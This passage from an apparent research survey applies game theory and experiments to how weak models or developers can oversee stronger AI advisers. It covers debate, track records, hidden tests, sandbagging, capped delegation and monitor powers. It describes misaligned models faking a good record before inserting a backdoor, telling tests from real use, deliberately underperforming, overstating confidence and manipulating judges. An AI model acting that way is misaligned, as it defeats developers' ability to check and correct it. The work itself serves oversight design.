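| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, did about as well as chance after reading the debates, so the false side's arguments had cancelled out the advantage it had without them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

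Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges after giving them true or false beliefs. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model, so diversity seems to matter among judges as well as advisers.

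Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The advisers were instances of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The average for consultancy combines large effects in opposite directions. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Among people who were right at first but had a consultant that wrongly disagreed with them, only 49% still gave the right answer afterwards, and only 40% of those with mainstream views did. By these figures, consulting a single adviser is better than judging alone only if the adviser argues for the truth more than about 52%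 of the time. The consultants did not choose their lies to do the most damage, so a real adversary could raise this threshold.

### Why the results differ

Whether a second adviser helps depends partly on whether the advisers have evidence that the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Debaters in these studies could win by quoting the right passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) mostly used tasks in which the judge had all the information, and found smaller gains. Rahman and colleagues' advisers had sources to cite, which may have helped their judges in a similar way. A weak model that reviews code can usually read all of it, so it would gain less from quotations and more from help in finding the flaw.

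The results also depend on how the advisers get their positions. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. assigned positions, so half of the consultants had to argue for a false answer. That makes consultancy look worse than it would with an honest consultant. Elasky et al. let the models argue for what they believed, which is a fairer test of ordinary use. But assigned positions are more informative for a developer worried about an adversary, because they show what happens when a capable model tries to mislead.

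The gap in ability between adviser and judge can be too small or too large for debate to help. Most of the larger models that Carro and colleagues tested could already answer about nine questions in ten correctly, so debate could add little. Gemma answered fewer correctly but could not tell good arguments from bad ones. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the Gemini proposer solved 63% of the puzzles alone and its judge only 13%, yet the judge could still use the critic's objections. A puzzle solution is easy to check once someone has pointed out the contradiction, unlike a claim about an unfamiliar technology. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarise, found that debate and three other oversight methods all succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

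Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which gives the debaters more reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate made models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly.

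In the main experiments above, the two strong models never both tried to lead the judge to the same wrong verdict. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, the judges that saw a critic scored within three points of the critic, so their improvement depended on the critic's honesty. If the critic had deliberately endorsed a harmful change, the judge would have had no objection to check and would probably have done no better than with a single consultant.

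## Can a good track record make an adviser safe to trust?

A weak model that cannot find a second adviser with suitable aims can still look at the first one's track record. If the strong model's last thousand reports were all true, that seems a good reason to believe the next one, but its strength depends on what a model with bad aims would have reported in the same cases.

### Friends and enemies

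*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses an adviser whose motives the receiver does not know. The adviser is either a friend, which wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, which wants the opposite. The adviser gives advice repeatedly, and the receiver finds out after each decision whether the advice was true. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy may also tell the truth for a while to gain credibility, then use that credibility to deceive the receiver with a lie.

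Let α be the probability that the adviser is a friend, and q the chance that an enemy would tell the truth in a given round. A lie exposes the enemy at once. After a truthful report, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of a friend = α/(1 − α) × 1/q.

Suppose α starts at 0.9 and the developer needs it to reach 0.998, the threshold found earlier for harmful changes that cause a loss of 10,000. The odds must then rise from 9 to about 526, a factor of 58.

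| Chance q that an enemy would also tell the truth | Truthful reports needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 405 |
| 0.999 | 4,067 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Six reports can therefore be better evidence than four thousand if an enemy would have been strongly tempted to lie in those six cases.

### Why an enemy waits

A two-round example shows how q depends on the stakes. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the weak model chooses a number between 0 and 1. It loses the squared distance between its number and the state, multiplied by the stakes, and an enemy gains whatever the weak model loses. The stakes are 1 in the first round and S in the second, and α is 0.8.

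An enemy lies in the second round because it has no reputation left to protect, but in the first round it has to weigh the gain from lying against the loss of credibility. Let p = 0.8 + 0.2q be the probability that the first report is true. Lying in the first round gains the enemy p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 immediately, but the weak model will then ignore it in the second round, so the enemy loses S × [(0.8/p)² − 1/4]. If the enemy sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth in equilibrium, these two amounts must be equal.

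| Stakes S in the second round | Chance q of a truthful first report from an enemy | α after a truthful first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 2.6 or more | 1 | 0.80 |

If the second decision matters at least 2.6 times as much as the first, an enemy always tells the truth in the first round, so the weak model can't learn from that round whether its adviser is a friend or an enemy. The developer still gets accurate advice in the meantime, but a model waiting for one chance to insert a backdoor will have exactly the same track record as a friend.

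A developer might raise the stakes in small steps, so that an enemy always has some reason to lie now. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related game in which the receiver, not the adviser, may have a hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best equilibrium starts with small stakes and increases them at a rate that keeps a biased receiver indifferent between revealing itself and continuing to cooperate. The same idea could help a developer test an adviser, but only if the developer controls the stakes. It doesn't help if a routine change happens to offer an opening for a catastrophic attack.

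The threat to stop listening after a lie must also be credible. The weak model loses nothing by ignoring an adviser whose interests are completely opposed to the developer's, but an adviser whose interests partly match would still be useful after a lie. If both sides can renegotiate, they will prefer resuming cooperation to carrying out a punishment that hurts them both. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) proves that the receiver of the advice then cannot get close to its best outcome, however long the relationship lasts. It has to compromise, for instance by sometimes choosing the action the adviser prefers in return for the truth. A developer that caught its most capable model in a lie would face the same temptation to keep using it.

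### Lies that look like mistakes

In Sobel's model, a single false report exposes an enemy, because a friend is never wrong. Real advisers, however, make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers with imperfect information, such as financial gurus, and shows that a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming fully certain of the dishonesty.

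Suppose an honest strong model judges 95% of code changes correctly. A dishonest one has the same ability but reverses one verdict in 20 at random, so it is right 90.5% of the time. Each wrong verdict multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 0.05/0.095, or about 0.53, and each right one multiplies them by 1.05. If the model is dishonest, it takes roughly 135 verdicts for those odds to fall to a tenth of their starting value, and about seven of those verdicts will be lies. Seven lies could do serious harm if the model told them only about the most harmful changes instead of at random.

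*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an adviser whose honesty and ability are both unknown. An AI agent reports whether it is likely to succeed at a task, and a user then delegates the task or does it herself. A strategic agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium when the game has two rounds. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate its confidence without appearing dishonest.

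The researchers also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour eliminates 68% of what the user could have gained from delegation. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she understood exactly how the model misreports, because she could no longer use its reports to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

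The user in this game sees how the agent performs only when she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence, so that she does the task herself. Similarly, if nobody checks the changes that a weak model blocks, the strong model could falsely object to sound changes without damaging its record.

### When an honest adviser distorts its advice

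Concern for its reputation can make an adviser lie even when it shares the receiver's goals. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, the adviser may be either friendly or biased. A friendly adviser wants exactly what the receiver wants, now and later, while a biased one always wants the same action regardless of the facts. Both have imperfect evidence, and the receiver learns the truth after each decision.

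In code review, the biased adviser might always want approval. Suppose half of all changes are sound, the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the probability of a friend is 0.8. If a friend reports honestly and a biased adviser recommends everything, the weak model should update as follows:

| Report | The change turns out to be | New probability of a friend |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | sound | 0.75 |
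| "Approve" | harmful | 0.50 |
| "Block" | sound or harmful | 1.00 |

A recommendation to approve lowers the adviser's reputation even when it is correct, because biased advisers make it more often. A friendly adviser that believes a change is sound must therefore choose between helping with this decision and having more influence over the next one. If the weak model chooses how much to trust each change, and its loss is the square of its error, Morris's formulas imply that the friendly adviser will start objecting to changes it believes are sound once the next decision matters about 34 times as much as this one. This assumes that a biased adviser cares equally about both decisions.

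Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough to the friendly adviser, the first report conveys no information. The friendly adviser objects so often that its objections become uninformative, and the biased adviser then has no reason to behave differently. The receiver therefore doesn't learn which changes are sound or which kind of adviser it has.

This failure requires a bias in a known direction and evidence that the adviser cannot prove it had. Sobel's enemy wants the wrong action in every state, so telling the truth never harms a friend's reputation. A friend that dislikes lying for its own sake would also be less likely to distort its advice. A developer can reduce the problem by having the strong model submit its evidence, such as a failing test, and judging it on that evidence rather than on how often it objects. Otherwise, the developer may favour models that raise false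 alarms because doing so makes them look careful.

### Many messages without feedback

A long series of consistent reports counts as a track record only if the receiver at some point learns the truth. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that a perfectly rational receiver who never learns it may remain uncertain even after infinitely many messages.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a software library is safe. The strong model runs many independent checks, each of which gives the right answer 75% of the time, and reports every result. In the long run, 75% of its reports say "safe". Either the library is safe and the model is honest, or the library is unsafe and the model reverses every result. If the model is honest with probability 0.8, and the library was initially as likely to be safe as not, the probability that the library is safe settles at 0.8, and more reports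 would not change it.

An adviser that only wants the library accepted doesn't need to run any checks. It can send random messages, 75% of which say "safe", to imitate an honest adviser describing a safe library. If this kind of adviser is the only alternative to an honest one, the probability that the library is safe settles at 5/6.

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, letting receivers check the truth does not stop this kind of deception, because too few of them find the check worthwhile. An adviser's concern for its reputation can stop the deception, but it can also leave babbling, where the advice carries no information, as the only equilibrium. The weak model therefore needs cases in which it learns the right answer independently. It could ask the strong model to assess libraries whose flaws the developer already knows, as long as the strong model cannot recognise those libraries.

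### A guarantee that requires no trust

If the weak model gets feedback after every decision, it can limit its losses without estimating α or the adviser's strategy. It can use a standard method from online learning, the study of decisions that a learner makes one after another while receiving feedback. The method is called Hedge, and *MetaCURL* (2024) describes its steps. With two options, "follow the adviser" and "ignore the adviser", it works like this:

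1. Give each option a weight of 1/2.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.
3. Afterwards, multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is what that option cost or would have cost. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The number η sets how quickly the weights change. *Regret* is the difference between the rule's total loss and the total loss of whichever option turned out better over all T rounds. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. If no single loss exceeds L, the average regret with two options is at most

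(ln 2)/η + TL²η/8.

The first term is large if the rule learns too slowly, and the second if it reacts too strongly to single losses. Choosing η = √(8 ln 2 / T)/L makes them equal and gives a bound of

L × √((T/2) ln 2).

For 10,000 decisions with L = 1, the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per decision. It holds even for an adversarial adviser that knows the rule, as long as the adviser cannot predict the random choices. A developer who doesn't know the number of decisions in advance can lower η over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) gives a bound for this case, which is only about 83 for the same 10,000 decisions.

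But if a single mistake can cause a loss of 10,000, the bound for the same number of decisions is about 589,000. In the earlier high-stakes example, the developer could gain at most 9,500 from approving all the sound changes among 10,000, so the guarantee is useless. The weak model would need about 3.5 billion decisions to bring the bound down to 0.1 per decision.

A rule cautious enough for such losses barely learns. Suppose following the adviser has been better by 1 in each of the 10,000 rounds. With η set for L = 10,000, the rule follows the adviser only 50.6% of the time. A larger η would let the rule benefit from good advice sooner, but the rule would then almost certainly follow the adviser when it told the catastrophic lie.

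Hedge also requires knowing the loss each option would have caused in every round. After blocking a change, the developer would still have to find out whether it was harmful. A backdoor would count as a success for the adviser until someone found it.

### Tests that look like the real task

A hostile adviser can save its bad advice for high-stakes tasks only if it can recognise them. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose testing a model on tasks that it cannot tell apart from the real one. The developer resets the model's memory after each task by running a fresh copy, so the model doesn't know whether it has already passed some tests or whether the current task is real.

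In the paper's model, there are N tests and then possibly one real task. A misaligned model gains R if it does harm in the real task, loses 1 if it does that task properly, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. Suppose the developer deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. Because the model cannot distinguish the tasks, it behaves well with the same probability p in each. Its average payoff is

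p^N × [R(1 − p) − p],

which is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). If p were 1, the model would pass every test but never achieve its own aim. It must therefore take some risk of misbehaving in a test, and this is what exposes it. The table uses R = 9.

| Number of tests | Good behaviour per task | Passes every test | Passes and then does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 5.9% |
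| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 86% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Chen and colleagues call this *screening*. In the first example, a developer that starts at α = 0.9 could reach 0.998 with 30 tests. If R were 99, the model would be more likely to behave well to get one chance to do harm, so the developer would need about 300 tests.

Testing can also *discipline* a misaligned model that the developer deploys. A model with R = 99 is willing to behave well up to 99% of the time in exchange for being deployed. If the developer ran very many tests and set the pass mark just below 99%, the model would pass by behaving well about 99% of the time. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a sound change and −9 for a harmful one, the model would be worth about 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 to the developer on average, compared with 0 if the developer rejected it.

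Discipline at this level requires the developer to commit to the pass mark. Otherwise, the developer would want to deploy any model that behaves well more than 90% of the time, even after a poor test result. The model would predict this and behave worse. Screening doesn't need this commitment if the developer can reset the model's memory. If the model remembers its tests, the developer can still keep it uncertain by randomizing the number of tests, but Chen and colleagues prove that such tests are worthless without commitment.

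These results hold even if the model can detect clues to whether it is being tested, provided that every clue it could see in the real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Suppose a certain detail appears in every real task but in only 1% of tests. The model can behave perfectly until it sees that detail, so 1,000 tests are about as effective as ten exact imitations of the real task. If the detail never appears in tests, the model can pass them all and then do harm in the real task.

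Current models can often tell tests from real use. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models did this far better than chance when shown transcripts. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 5 can tell the two apart when asked, although it rarely mentions the difference in more realistic tests.

Hidden tests suit code review relatively well, because a developer can mix old changes that have known flaws in with new ones. An opportunity for a catastrophic attack is harder to imitate. A test that offers the model control of an important system must either look fake to a capable model or give it real control. The developer must also recognise bad behaviour in the test, which Chen and colleagues expect to be difficult for some of the most valuable tasks.

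### Ability can be hidden but not faked

A model may also influence its record by appearing less capable than it is, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. A model that deliberately misses a flaw looks the same as one that cannot find it. Bergemann and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that a model can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but cannot pass a test beyond its ability. A high score therefore proves that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a low score does not establish an upper limit.

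In some experiments, models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In others, models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities but kept their general scores. Training a model to reveal its full ability may not fix this, because the model can avoid trying the relevant behaviour during training, and training can't reinforce behaviour that the model never tries.

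Sandbagging matters when a developer uses test scores to decide how much freedom a model gets. Suppose a model decides how much of a system to rewrite. As in the access example, it prefers θ + b when the right amount is θ. It cannot rewrite more than its capability c allows, and the developer can forbid rewrites above a cap.

The best cap for a model with a known bias b is 1 − b, or c if c is lower. A cap k forces the model to choose k whenever θ is above k − b. The best single action for those cases is the average of θ across them, (1 + k − b)/2. Setting this equal to k gives k = 1 − b, so a more biased model needs a lower cap.

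The developer knows how bias varies with capability but has to infer capability from a test. The table shows two cases, each with a weaker model (c = 0.8) and a stronger one (c = 1).

| Case | Model | Bias | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | weaker | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | stronger | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bias rises with capability | weaker | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| | stronger | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Testing works perfectly when more capable models are less biased. The stronger model passes the hard test because passing gets it the higher cap. The weaker, more biased model would also benefit from that cap but cannot pass.

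When bias rises with capability, the stronger model fails the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Any rule that gives more freedom for a lower score has this problem, so the developer can do no better than ignore the test and set one cap for both models. If the two models are equally likely, the best common cap is 1 − √((0.1² + 0.4²)/2), or about 0.71, which is too strict for the weaker model and too loose for the stronger one.

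Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias first rises and then falls as capability increases, the developer should give models of intermediate capability a common cap and relax the cap only for models whose scores prove they are capable enough to have little bias.

Developers do not know which case applies to their models. More capable models might understand human aims better, but they might also pursue their own aims more effectively. Requiring stricter safeguards for models that score higher on dangerous tasks is sensible if the models do their best on the tests. But it also gives a misaligned model a reason to score badly, and the developer can remove that reason only by ensuring that a low score never brings more freedom than a high one.

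## How should advice and authority be arranged?

However well a developer has tested its strong model, it must still decide which model makes the final decision. The weak model can make it, treating the strong model's messages as advice, or the strong model can make it within limits. The developer must then choose who sets those limits and what information each model receives.

### Five arrangements compared

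The table compares the arrangements in the earlier access example, where the right level θ lies between 0 and 1 and the strong model's payoff is highest at θ + b. It shows the developer's average loss, which is the average squared error in the level granted.

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Plain talk | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
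| Talk through a noisy mediator | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Free delegation | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Delegation with a cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

The figures for plain talk assume the most informative equilibrium. A mediator hears the strong model's report and then makes a recommendation, which the weak model may ignore. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3.

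Under free delegation, the strong model always grants b too much, so the loss is b². (Near the top of the scale this means grants slightly above 1. If 1 is a hard limit, the loss for b = 0.1 is 0.0093 instead of 0.01.)

The best cap is 1 − b, as in the earlier discussion of hidden ability. The strong model then gets its way as long as θ is below 1 − 2b. Above that point it always grants 1 − b, which misses θ by at most b in either direction. The average loss is

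(1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

Capped delegation has the lowest loss at every bias in the table, and its advantage is greatest when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, its loss is about 0.0001, compared with about 0.003 for plain talk. At b = 0.3, free delegation is worse than ignoring the strong model, but the cap makes delegation worthwhile. The cap stays useful until b reaches 1/2, where it fixes the grant at 0.5 for all code.

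### Why giving up the decision helps

In a conversation, only vague ranges are credible, because the strong model expects the weak model to correct any precise number. Under delegation, the weak model gives up the right to make that correction. The developer then accepts an error of b in most decisions but benefits from everything the strong model knows about θ.

Suppose b = 0.1 and θ = 0.4. If the models talk, the strong model sends the message "high" and the weak model grants 0.65, which is 0.25 too much. With delegation, the strong model grants 0.5, which is 0.1 too much. Talk does better for some values of θ. If θ is 0.15, for example, the message "low" leads to exactly the right grant, while delegation gives 0.25. But talk also produces much larger errors, which make its average error larger than delegation's.

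The weak model must let the strong model's grants stand, as it promised. When the strong model grants 0.5, the weak model can infer that θ is 0.4 and has a reason to lower the grant. If it did so regularly, the strong model would start choosing higher grants to compensate, and its grants would again be only advice. The developer should therefore enforce the strong model's permission in software that the weak model cannot override.

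Goltsman and colleagues proved that no binding rule, even a randomized one, does better than the simple cap. For example, suppose b = 0.1 and the developer lowers the grant by 0.01 whenever θ is below 0.5. This brings those grants closer to θ and reduces the average loss by about 0.001. But the strong model could now get its preferred grant by claiming a slightly higher θ. To discourage this, the developer must make the grants for every higher claim less predictable, which adds at least 0.0075 to the average loss, about eight times the gain.

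The comparison assumes that the strong model plays its equilibrium strategy. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly announced θ + b instead, so a weak model that knew b would have done better with advice than with delegation. A developer that relies on this needs evidence that the strong model will keep reporting this way when the stakes are real.

### What noise can add to a conversation

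A developer that wants the weak model to keep the decision can still improve on direct communication by placing a simple program between the two models as the mediator. The program has to add noise. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a program that only forwarded or withheld messages would not help, because the strong model could withhold the same information itself.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give an example for b = 0.1. The channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one, and the weak model cannot tell which. The strong model can now credibly distinguish three ranges of θ instead of two:

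| Range of θ | How the strong model reports it | Level the weak model grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | a random choice among all other messages | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | one particular message | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | another particular message | 0.66 |

A garbled message almost always looks like a report of the lowest range, and one in six messages that look like this is garbled. The weak model therefore grants 0.10 rather than 0.02, the middle of the range. The strong model's ideal grant at θ = 0 is also exactly 0.10, so it will report when a piece of code needs hardly any access.

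The finer ranges reduce the developer's average loss by 0.0028. Garbling adds back 0.0004 because some messages are lost, and another 0.0015 because the weak model cannot tell garbled messages from real ones. The net effect is a small drop in loss, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, which is the lowest any mediator can achieve at this bias.

Noise matters more when the bias is larger. Plain talk conveys nothing once the bias b reaches 1/4, but a mediator remains useful up to 1/2. Blume and colleagues trace the idea that noise can help to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time and releases it in only one of two states. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender released one, and this doubt makes communication possible where a reliable message would fail.

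For a bias of at most 1/8, two rounds of ordinary conversation work as well as the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues credit the method to Krishna and Morgan. For b = 0.1, their formulas give the following procedure:

1. The strong model says whether θ is above 0.2. If it is not, the weak model grants 0.1.
2. If it is, the two models hold a lottery by exchanging random messages at the same moment, so that neither controls the result. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends, and the weak model grants 0.6.
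3. Otherwise, the strong model says whether θ is above 0.4, and the weak model grants 0.3 or 0.7.

The lottery makes it risky for the strong model to exaggerate in the first step. If θ is just below 0.2, its ideal grant is about 0.3, but claiming a higher θ could result in a grant of 0.6. The average loss is again 0.030.

Both methods require the strong model to have no other way to reach the weak model. They also help only if the adviser is strategically vague, because noise would only destroy information if the adviser announced θ + b.

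### If the developer does not know the bias

Capped delegation still works reasonably well if the developer is unsure how large the bias is. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the formula for the common cap in the sandbagging example, 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, also usually gives the best cap in this case. Asking the strong model about its bias would not help, because it could understate its bias to get a higher cap.

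Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. The best cap is then about 0.79, and the average loss is 0.030. If the developer knew which bias the model had, the average loss would be 0.027, so the uncertainty adds only 0.003. With a model whose bias was exactly 0.15, the average of the two, the loss would be only 0.018.

Bergemann and colleagues use this setup to value *interpretability*, meaning how precisely the developer knows the bias. They find that interpretability is worth more when the average bias is lower, because the developer then gives the model more freedom and has more to lose from a wrong estimate. When the average bias is large, uncertainty can even reduce the developer's expected loss. The loss is 0.075 if the bias is exactly 0.4, but 0.073 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The cap limits the damage when the bias is 0.5, and when it is 0.3 the model's choices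 are closer to what the developer wants.

The developer also does not need to know the direction of the bias if it knows the size. If the bias could be either +0.3 or −0.3, the developer can allow only grants between 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.054 in both cases, the same as if the developer knew the direction.

A hostile model is much more dangerous. Under a cap of 0.9, the best cap for b = 0.1, an adversary would grant 0.9 to code that needs little access and 0 to code that needs a lot. The average loss would be about 0.52, compared with 0.083 for ignoring the model. Delegation with this cap is therefore better than ignoring the model only if the chance of an adversary is below about 15%. Advice does not carry this risk if the weak model knows that it faces an adversary, because the weak model can ignore the messages.

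A narrower permitted range limits what an adversary can do. If the strong model has no bias with probability 0.9 and is hostile otherwise, the best range is 0.24 to 0.76, which is the trust region for α = 0.9 in the earlier example. Dworczak and Smolin suggest using trust regions as guardrails on delegation. They are cautiously optimistic about using AI advice in high-stakes settings, as long as people keep final authority over actions.

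### How much power should a weak monitor have?

So far, the developer has set the limits itself, but it cannot do this for thousands of tasks a day and may want the weak model to do it instead. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this arrangement. The weak model, now a *monitor*, cannot do the task or observe θ, but it can observe the strong model's bias b, perhaps by reading the reasoning the strong model writes before it acts. The monitor may also have its own bias w, so that its target is θ + w.

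The developer can give the monitor one of three powers:

- *Approval.* The monitor either gives the strong model a free hand or imposes a default grant of 0.5. Trusted monitors in AI safety research have a similar power when they choose between an untrusted model's output and a safe fallback.
- *Permission sets.* The monitor chooses which grants the strong model may make. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to software that restricts which tools an AI agent can use.
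- *Reward design.* The monitor chooses how the strong model's reward depends on the grant. If b = 0.1 and w = 0, it can subtract 0.2 from the reward for each unit of access. The strong model then does best by granting exactly θ.

An unbiased monitor should have the most power, because reward design removes the strong model's bias completely. With permission sets, an unbiased monitor only matches the losses of capped delegation. With approval, it matches free delegation or the default grant, whichever has the lower loss.

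A biased monitor uses its power to move the strong model toward its own aim. Suppose w = 0.1 and the strong model has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. The table gives the developer's average loss, calculated from Bergemann and colleagues' formulas.

| Chance that the strong model is biased | Approval | Permission sets | Reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
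| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

If this monitor has the power of approval, it lets the strong model act freely in both cases. The developer's loss is then zero if the strong model is unbiased and 0.09 if it is biased.

With permission sets, an unbiased strong model grants too little by the monitor's objective, so the monitor imposes a minimum grant of 0.2. This raises the loss from zero to 0.003. The monitor caps a biased model at 0.9, although the developer would prefer 0.7. With reward design, the outcome is always the monitor's ideal, θ + 0.1, which gives the developer a loss of 0.01 in every case.

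The developer should therefore give the monitor more power when the strong model is more likely to be biased, and less when the monitor is more biased. If the strong model is biased 5% of the time, reward design is best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, permission sets are best between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval is best above that. Even a monitor that is a third as biased as the strong model can do harm if it corrects a model that usually needs no correction.

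### Making a biased monitor honest

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a scheme under which the strong model always grants exactly θ, even though the monitor is biased and the developer knows only an upper limit on that bias. The developer gives the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules, with one schedule to exactly cancel each possible bias of the strong model.

Without a further safeguard, the monitor would deliberately choose the wrong schedule. If w = 0.1 and b = 0.3, it would choose the schedule for a bias of 0.2, and the strong model would grant θ + 0.1. To prevent this, each schedule also offers the strong model two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8. The developer sets the rewards for these actions so that the strong model never takes them if the monitor has chosen the right schedule. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the strong model will grant 1.8 whenever θ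 is above 0.9. This raises the monitor's average loss from 0.01 to 0.056, so the monitor does better by choosing the right schedule.

This result requires the monitor to know the strong model's bias exactly. Developers cannot currently ensure that, and Betley and colleagues found that some models deny influences that measurably change their answers. If an honest monitor misjudged the bias by even 0.02, the strong model would take an extreme action in 2% of cases, and the developer's average loss would be about 0.014, compared with 0.01 if the developer let this monitor design the rewards freely.

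The strong model must also respond to rewards exactly as the theory predicts, and it must really be able to take the extreme actions. A developer would have to give an untrusted model the ability to do something drastic and rely on the reward schedule to prevent it. An adversarial model unaffected by the reward could take the extreme action at once.

### Quotas

When decisions are yes or no, a cap can't limit the strong model to moderate actions, because there are none. A developer can instead limit how often the strong model gives each answer. If about 5 in 100 changes are harmful, the developer can require the strong model to flag exactly 5 in every batch of 100. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein analysed such quotas in 2007.

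A quota stops a strong model from recommending every change. Since the model can't increase the number of approvals, it has no reason to hide the harmful changes unless it prefers them to the sound ones. As with rankings, even a slight preference for good work makes its choice honest.

But a quota fixes only the number of flags, and there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 changes out of 100. The table assumes that exactly 5 changes are harmful and that the weak model approves the 95 that aren't flagged. Each sound change it approves adds 1 to the total, and each harmful one subtracts either 9 or 1,000.

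| Changes that the strong model flags | Harmful changes approved | Total payoff if each costs 9 | Total payoff if each costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 harmful ones | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 harmful and 1 sound | 1 | 85 | −906 |
| 5 at random | 4.75 on average | 47.5 | −4,660 |
| 5 sound ones | 5 | 45 | −4,910 |

If a harmful change subtracts 9 from the total, a weak model without advice would approve everything and end up with 50. An adversary that has to meet the quota can lower this only to 45, because it can block at most five sound changes. Following the advice is then worthwhile if α, the probability that the strong model is truthful, is above 0.10. Without the quota, an adversary could object to every sound change, and α would have to be above 0.68.

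If a harmful change causes a loss of 1,000, α must be above 0.98, as with the earlier check against known statistics. An adversary that wants a single harmful change approved can also flag the other four correctly, so most of its flags will be right.

A fixed quota also forces an honest model to make errors, because the number of harmful changes varies from batch to batch. If each change has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a batch of 100 contains exactly five harmful changes only 18% of the time. With a quota of five, an honest model that finds eight must leave three unflagged. On average, the quota lets through 0.86 harmful changes per batch, or 17% of them. With a batch of 10,000 and a quota of 500, the share falls to about 2%. When the stakes are high, the developer should treat the quota as a minimum and let the strong model flag more.

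### What to show the adviser

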